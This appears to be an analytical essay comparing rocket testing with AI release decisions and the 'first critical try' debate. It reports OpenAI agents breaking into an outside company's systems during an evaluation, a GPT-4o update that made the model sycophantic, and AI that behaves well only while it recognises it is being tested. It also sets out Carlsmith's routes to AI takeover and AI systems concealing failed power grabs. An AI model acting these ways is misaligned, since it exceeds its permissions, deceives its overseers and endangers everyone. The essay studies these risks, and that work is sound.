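Rejecting a model and trying again creates a subtler problem, because an unsafe model may eventually pass the tests by luck. Suppose each unsafe model has a 10 per cent chance of passing. If a developer produces three in a row and would release the first to pass, it has a 27 per cent chance of releasing one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after shelving its predecessor. Nothing suggests that Astra passed by luck, but a developer in this position would learn more from new tests than from the ones the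 previous version failed.

Companies also need rules for deciding when a stronger model requires new tests. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment if a model had at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements from further training. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, could require new tests even for an existing model if new features or conditions of use meant the old results no longer applied.

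OpenAI's broader rule fits the history of rockets better. Ariane 5's guidance unit was nearly unchanged from Ariane 4, so a rule triggered only by changes to the unit would not have required a new test. Compute is easy to measure before training ends, but it predicts a model's ability imperfectly and its conduct even less well.

Some laws use compute thresholds as well. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that it had written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on those legal thresholds.

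According to the FAA's draft guide, small changes to a rocket, such as refining its guidance algorithms, should not reduce the weight given to its past flights. AI developers probably can't make the same exception for small changes. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic was supposed to be subtle, and nobody can yet predict which small changes in training will affect a model's behavior.

### Harm before release

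In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into an outside company's systems during an evaluation. A model can therefore affect outsiders before its release, and even before anyone uses it for real work.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. It was also rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). "Critical" is the highest level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. In June, the company had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach that level.

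In 2024, the first stage of China's Tianlong-3 rocket broke free during a ground engine test and climbed several kilometres. This would count as a flight under the FAA's 2005 guide, which defines flight as beginning when a rocket "normally or inadvertently" lifts off. AI developers could likewise treat a model as being in use from the moment it can reach outside systems, even if they call the exercise a test.

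Part 450 lets a company rely on containment only if the rocket lacks the energy to send anything dangerous beyond the cleared area. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is running it on a computer with no outside connection, rather than instructing it not to leave a connected one. If a model may be able to break through software barriers, its staged release should begin with its first test inside the company.

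### The cost of waiting

OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but did not want them to become routine, because it believed they keep the best tools from the people and businesses that need them, including those who defend computer systems. It had found Sol better at finding and repairing weaknesses than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol discovered bugs but did not turn them into a full working attack on its own. If that was typical, each week of delay left open some weaknesses that defenders could have repaired.

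If attackers already have an equally capable model, delaying this one hurts defenders and achieves little. If they don't, a delay of a few weeks could let hospitals and banks fix their systems before attackers get the model. The executive order tries to secure that head start by having developers and the government choose trusted partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure. Twenty companies is a small start, though, and most organisations with vulnerable systems would still have to wait.

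The detection formula shows roughly how much a longer delay would help. The government's 30 days are for its own tests. But suppose a developer used each of the periods discussed in Washington for a limited release with 10,000 conversations a day.

| Length of limited release | Chance of finding a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations | Once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 75% | 13% |
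| 30 days | 95% | 26% |
| 90 days | over 99.9% | 59% |

Extending a limited release from 14 days to 30 is quite valuable for finding a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Extending it from 30 days to 90 adds little for that behaviour, but it more than doubles the chance of finding one that occurs once in a million conversations. Adding users would achieve the same thing faster, but it would expose more people sooner. The right length for a limited release depends on which rare behaviour would be bad enough to justify the wait.

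### Harm that nobody can recall

If a harm develops slowly, adding users cannot make up for a short release. Someone may take months to become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and a hidden flaw in software that a model wrote may do no damage until an attacker finds it. A 30-day release could reach a million people and still end before either problem became visible.

If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it for everyone, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. Withdrawal protects future users but does not undo bad advice that someone has already followed, or return stolen data. If people have downloaded the model, as with GPT-2, the developer can't even stop further use.

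A limited release makes a rare disaster less likely while it lasts, because people use the model less. If the chance of a disaster is one in 10 million per conversation, 300,000 conversations still carry a 3 per cent risk of at least one, and the damage could be as great as if the whole public had access. Part 450 addresses this problem in rockets by limiting the harm from each foreseeable failure as well as the average harm. The closest AI equivalent would be to deny early versions the tools and access that a disaster would require, but then the limited release would give no evidence about how the model behaves once it has them.

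## The dispute over an attempt that cannot be repeated

Developers can learn from a failed launch or a bad model release only if someone survives to try again. Some AI researchers fear that the first sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from people if its makers got it wrong. Building it would then be a "first critical try", a first attempt whose failure would rule out a second. After Starship's first flight in April 2023, people began arguing about whether rockets show how such an attempt would go.

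### Yudkowsky's remark about Starship

Whitman Cobb (2023), in *Why the explosion of Elon Musk's SpaceX rocket was a 'very successful failure'*, reports that Starship exploded about three minutes into the flight and that SpaceX called the test a success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about AI, drew a different lesson in a tweet quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*. He wrote that someone whose most powerful rocket doesn't reach orbit and land safely the first time may be a great rocket executive but is "not qualified to run an AGI company". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of what people can. Yudkowsky added that no other human was qualified either.

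Many readers took this as an attack on Elon Musk. The investor Paul Graham objected that the trade-off between risk and benefit is totally different in the two cases. Yudkowsky answered that Musk could not have made the first flight perfect and should not have tried. His argument was about people in general, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, has to be safe on the first attempt, because a failure would kill everyone.
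2. That is much harder than getting a new rocket to orbit and back.
3. A species that could do the harder thing first time would also do the easier thing first time.
4. Starship failed on its first flight.
5. So people can't make a superintelligence safe first time, and they should stop trying to build one.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Graham's objection does not undermine it, because the first premise already includes the difference in stakes. The third premise is the weak one, since people often fail at things they could have done with more time and money.

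### What a first-time success would cost

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed that premise in a comment on Mowshowitz's post. He argued that Starship's failure would show little even if using a powerful AI without losing control of it were exactly as hard as getting a rocket with twice the thrust of any yet tested to fly correctly on its first attempt.

SpaceX could accept losing the rocket and did not go to great lengths to save it. Musk had said before the launch that success might take several tries, according to a New York Times report quoted in *El Mo Drax's Supersonic Rocket Ship Blowed Up*, a post on the blog emptywheel. Christiano thought the flight had been far more than 90 per cent likely to fail. If so, failure was likely whether or not SpaceX could have succeeded with more effort. Suppose SpaceX's approach fails 95 per cent of the time if a first-time success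 is humanly possible, and 99 per cent of the time if it isn't. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would be only 51 per cent sure, after the explosion, that a first-time success was humanly impossible.

Christiano thought the useful question was how much more it costs to succeed on the first try. An extra 10 per cent would be "real but manageable". Doubling the cost would be a problem, though nowhere near doom, and a tenfold increase would require solving a hard political problem. He thought the explosion showed only that developing Starship without a failure would have cost at least 1 per cent more, or maybe 10. He guessed that the true figure was much higher, but for other reasons. He concluded that an AI company should not count on the fastest and easiest method turning out fine. It should expect to give up some of its lead, or to work under rules that forbid the easiest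 method.

One critic replied that cutting the chance of failure tenfold would take at least ten times the money and time. Christiano rejected steeper estimates but called tenfold "a more reasonable best guess", with some quibbles. He considered the estimate beside the point, because the discussion was about turning a rocket that would almost certainly fail into one with decent odds of success.

It matters a great deal for AI, though, because decent odds of success are not enough if failure is permanent. The table takes a project with a 50 per cent chance of failing and shows how its cost would multiply under three invented rules.

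| Cost of each tenfold cut in the chance of failure | To reach 5% | To reach 0.5% | To reach 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Twice as much | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| Ten times as much | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Society could easily afford to get a critical try right under the first rule, but probably not under the third, even if AI were no harder than rocketry. Nobody in the exchange had data on which rule is closest to the truth, and the published lists of first flights record results but not what each company spent to avoid failure.

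Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky was assuming, without saying so, that making AI safe is so much harder than rocketry that succeeding on the first try might add 1,000 per cent to the cost of an AI project, compared with 10 per cent for a rocket. That could be true, but the argument would then depend on the difficulty of AI alignment, and the example of rocket failures would add almost nothing to it.

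A company may choose not to take more safety measures even when it has the means. Mowshowitz points out that SpaceX launched Starship before the intended pad was ready because nobody wanted to wait, although the company was hardly in a race. It also risked a long grounding by regulators. Mowshowitz makes better use of the Starship example than Yudkowsky does in his tweet, because he considers what people do under mild pressure rather than what they are capable of.

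### Viking 1 and Mars Observer

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He used space probes as examples because engineers can't go and repair one after launch.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software on 11 November 1982 to stop its ageing battery from draining too far. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. This cut off the link they needed to correct the mistake, and NASA never regained contact. Similarly, a developer who plans to retrain or switch off a misbehaving AI is relying on the AI not to interfere.

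Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, left Earth in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the cruise, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could put the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky stresses that the engineers had the advantages of earlier probes, exact knowledge of the relevant physics and a fairly simple system. AI developers understand the inner workings of their models far less well.

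Mars Observer supports his case better than Viking 1. The Viking error was in new software, and a rehearsal on a copy of the lander's computer might well have caught it, just as a bench test would have prevented the loss of Ariane 5. Mars Observer's leaking valve looks more like the Saturn V's igniter lines, because the harm depended on conditions in space that ordinary ground tests left out.

Two failures chosen to illustrate a danger can't show how common it is. Viking 1 also supports the other side, because in 1976 it landed successfully on Mars at the first American attempt, even though NASA could not have repaired it on the way down.

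Yudkowsky's main claim is that such successes come from extreme caution, and that a team without it would have well under a 10 per cent chance of landing a probe. Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, tried to check this in a reply to the post. CubeSats are small satellites that universities often built from ready-made parts, and about half of those launched up to 2009 never made contact or went silent within days. Landing a probe is much harder. Wagner put a clever but naive team's chance of success at 6 to 12 per cent for the rocket's upper stage and 2 to 4 per cent for the lander, and settled on about 0.3 per cent for both together. The numbers are guesses, one of which started from a ChatGPT estimate, but the rough conclusion seems sound. It shows that carelessness is dangerous, which few people on either side dispute.

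### How much carries over from weaker systems

The two sides also disagree about which claim is in dispute. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejected the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and accused Yudkowsky of equivocating between the two claims.

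Yudkowsky's own text from that year was more careful than this suggests. He wrote that people could gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from less powerful systems, but that nobody would survive the worst errors to learn from them. In 2026 he again denied holding the stronger view and complained that critics misrepresent him. People could learn something from weaker systems and still not learn enough.

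Several researchers who replied to Yudkowsky's post thought this did not address the real disagreement. Ryan Greenblatt called the disagreement quantitative, because people differ over how much of what they learn from weaker AI will still apply to stronger AI, and said the post has no argument that could settle the amount. Sam Marks agreed that there will be critical tries, but he expects the chance of disaster at each level of ability to depend heavily on earlier work with weaker models, including studies of how they misbehave and safety research done by the models themselves. How much this work helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker models resemble the stronger ones.

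*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* makes the optimistic version of this argument. It accepts that methods that worked on GPT-3 may fail on GPT-5.4, a much later OpenAI model, but argues that developers only need methods that keep working from one model to the next. A critic replied that this is enough only while models can't do anything drastic before their developers have updated the defences.

Taking small steps doesn't by itself reduce the total risk much. If one large jump in ability has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster, ten smaller steps with a 2 per cent chance each have a combined chance of about 18 per cent. The smaller steps help only if developers learn enough from each one to make the next much safer.

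Another reply to Yudkowsky shows how that can fail. Suppose physicists fear that a nuclear bomb of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb one tenth as large, then one fifth as large, gives little reassurance unless they know how to predict the effects of the large explosion from the small ones. Similarly, more flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the overflow that destroyed Ariane 5, but engineers would have found it by checking whether one number stayed within its limit on Ariane 5's trajectory. Experience with a weaker system is most useful when people know which quantity to measure and what limit it must not cross. AI researchers measure many things about their models, but they have no agreed measure of how close a model is to turning against its developers.

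Mowshowitz puts the pessimistic view more strongly, writing that tests on weaker AI can show that an alignment method won't work, but not that it will. That is literally true, since no test guarantees anything about a different system. But tests can still change how likely success is. Most of Ariane 5's guidance unit worked as it had on Ariane 4, and Delta's designers avoided many failures by studying Thor's.

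### Does there have to be a first critical try?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined the idea in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He points out that a first critical try need not be frightening, because failure may be very unlikely. For example, someone who drinks from a new bottle of water can't try again if it contains a deadly poison, but the chance of poison is tiny.

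People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as in Carlsmith's example of the Moon landing. They usually do this by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. He thinks the core of the worry about AI is that developers can't practise this way, and he treats that as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The Moon landing is a good example, though NASA's practice included real failures. Apollo 6, which flew more than a year before the landing, had problems in all three stages of its Saturn V.

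Carlsmith places the critical moment at the point where AI systems could disempower all humans if they tried, an ability he calls a decisive strategic advantage. From then on, safety depends on what the systems choose to do rather than on limits to what they can do. He distinguishes four ways they could reach that point.

| Who could take over | What would lead to disaster | Could people avoid reaching this point? |
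|---|---|---|
| One AI system alone | That system tries | Possibly, if everyone else stays strong enough to resist it |
| Several systems acting together | They all try, and they coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Several systems acting separately within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time | Harder still, because stopping them from communicating isn't enough |
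| Several systems acting separately over a long time | They all seek power before people can regain control | Easier than the previous case, because people have longer to respond |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure that no single system can ever take over. If that works, there will be no critical try of the first kind, in which one system could take over alone. He worries more about the second kind, in which several systems could take over together. For example, defending computers against a superintelligent hacker might take another superintelligent system, and the attackers and defenders together could then overpower everyone. Blocking secret communication between them might help for a while, as might relying on simpler tools whose workings people can check.

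The critical moment may also be hard to notice. The chance that a model would succeed if it tried to take over could rise gradually from one model to the next, with no clear point at which models became dangerous. Unlike a rocket crew, which knows when it is about to launch, an AI company could make its first critical try without realizing it.

Carlsmith's analysis weakens the simplest version of Yudkowsky's first premise, because it shows that some critical tries are avoidable. But he still expects that some group of AI systems will probably be able to take over eventually if companies keep building and deploying more powerful ones.

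Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI may help to build the next. If the tries never ended, the risk on each would have to fall quickly for there to be any chance of surviving them all. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. The chance of surviving n tries is then 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero. If the risks were instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving would never drop below one half. Kokotajlo and Marks both expect the tries to end, either in disaster or with AI systems that can safely manage everything after them.

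### First attempts in the launch record

Rocket failure rates show how well good engineers have done on first attempts at something difficult, but they are not estimates for AI. The table applies several failure rates from the rocket record to a series of independent attempts, all of which must succeed.

| Source of the risk | Risk on one try | At least one failure in 3 tries | In 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
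| New rockets from experienced companies, first flights, 1980 to 2002 | 33% | 70% | 98% |
| Early flights of new and modified American rockets from experienced companies | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| The Space Shuttle's first flight, estimated in hindsight | 8% | 23% | 58% |
| Cross and Vesely's figure for a company that has removed every hidden fault | 1.3% | 4% | 12% |
| NASA's limit for the risk to astronauts during ascent | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

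Christiano's side can point to how much the risk of first-flight failure varies. Experienced companies lost far fewer of their new rockets than novices did, so what teams learn on one rocket seems to help with the next. Some programmes that spent heavily on preparation also succeeded on the first launch, including the Saturn V, which flew almost perfectly.

The Shuttle is a closer match for a critical try. Its first orbital flight carried astronauts, so a failure would have killed them, and NASA prepared with hundreds of engine tests. The flight succeeded, but Hamlin later estimated a far higher risk than the most optimistic early estimate. Despite its care, NASA hadn't known how dangerous the flight was. This strongly supports Yudkowsky's view that people underestimate such risks, but not his claim that they can't succeed.

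Even Cross and Vesely's 1.3 per cent would be far too high if failure meant extinction. But almost every organisation in the record could have survived a failed launch, so the record does not show what people could do if they believed that failure would end everything and had decades to prepare.

Kokotajlo guesses that the odds for AI are much worse than the Shuttle's. He thinks one critical try would have about a two-in-three chance of success if ordinary overconfidence were the only added problem. Two independent tries would then have a 44 per cent chance of both succeeding. He puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if companies race each other, keep their work secret and understand their systems as poorly as they do now. These are judgements that nothing in the launch record could confirm.

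### How an AI model differs from a rocket

A rocket doesn't act against its makers, but an AI might, and Kokotajlo calls this a huge difference between AI and almost every other kind of engineering. A dummy with the mass of a human body can stand in for an astronaut on a test flight because the rocket responds to both in the same way. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine a spacecraft whose software has a hidden setting that always reads "test" until real astronauts are aboard. The setting affects many other calculations that nobody can inspect. Developers are in roughly that position with an AI that can recognise a test. If the AI also has goals they don't share, it has a reason to behave well until the test is over.

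An AI may also change during use. Kokotajlo suggests that a large group of AI systems working together for months could develop new ideas and abandon aims they had followed in short tests. He compares this to running a car in a workshop for a day and then driving it for ten years through Texas dust and Canadian snow.

Other differences favour the optimists. A launch company can't practise a maiden flight thousands of times, but an AI developer can copy a model and run it millions of times at little cost. The developer can change one detail at a time, reproduce a failure repeatedly, and examine the model's internal activity during each run. This kind of testing would be a large advantage if the runs resembled real use and the model did not recognise them as tests.

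Weaker AI systems can also help to make stronger ones safe, whereas a Falcon 1 rocket couldn't do any of the design work for Falcon 9. Greenblatt says most of the hope lies in handing safety research over to AI. Wagner also finds the idea promising but lists several objections. An AI might have to be trustworthy and highly capable before its safety research was useful, in which case people would already have needed to make such an AI safe. Research that makes AI more powerful might also be easier to automate than safety research, so a company would need the restraint to hold that work back.

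An AI that wanted to seize power would also face a first try. It would have to carry out an untested plan against billions of people whose reactions it couldn't fully predict, and if people noticed a failed attempt, they might be on their guard afterward. Critics who don't find this reassuring reply that the AI could conceal a failure and try again. An attempt that failed to give the AI power, such as releasing an engineered virus, could still kill everyone.

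Kokotajlo describes two ways to make a first critical try less dangerous. Developers could run large, realistic tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, so that the real attempt is no longer the first of its kind. They could also add monitoring and several layers of protection, so that a failure is no longer fatal. He places much of his remaining hope in methods for reading a model's internal activity. If the model began to deceive its developers, these methods might reveal the deception while they could still stop the model. But someone would have to act on the warning. In war games his group has run, AI systems told the chief executives of their companies that they could not reliably make the next model safe and needed more time. The people playing the chief executives overruled them because a rival was catching up.
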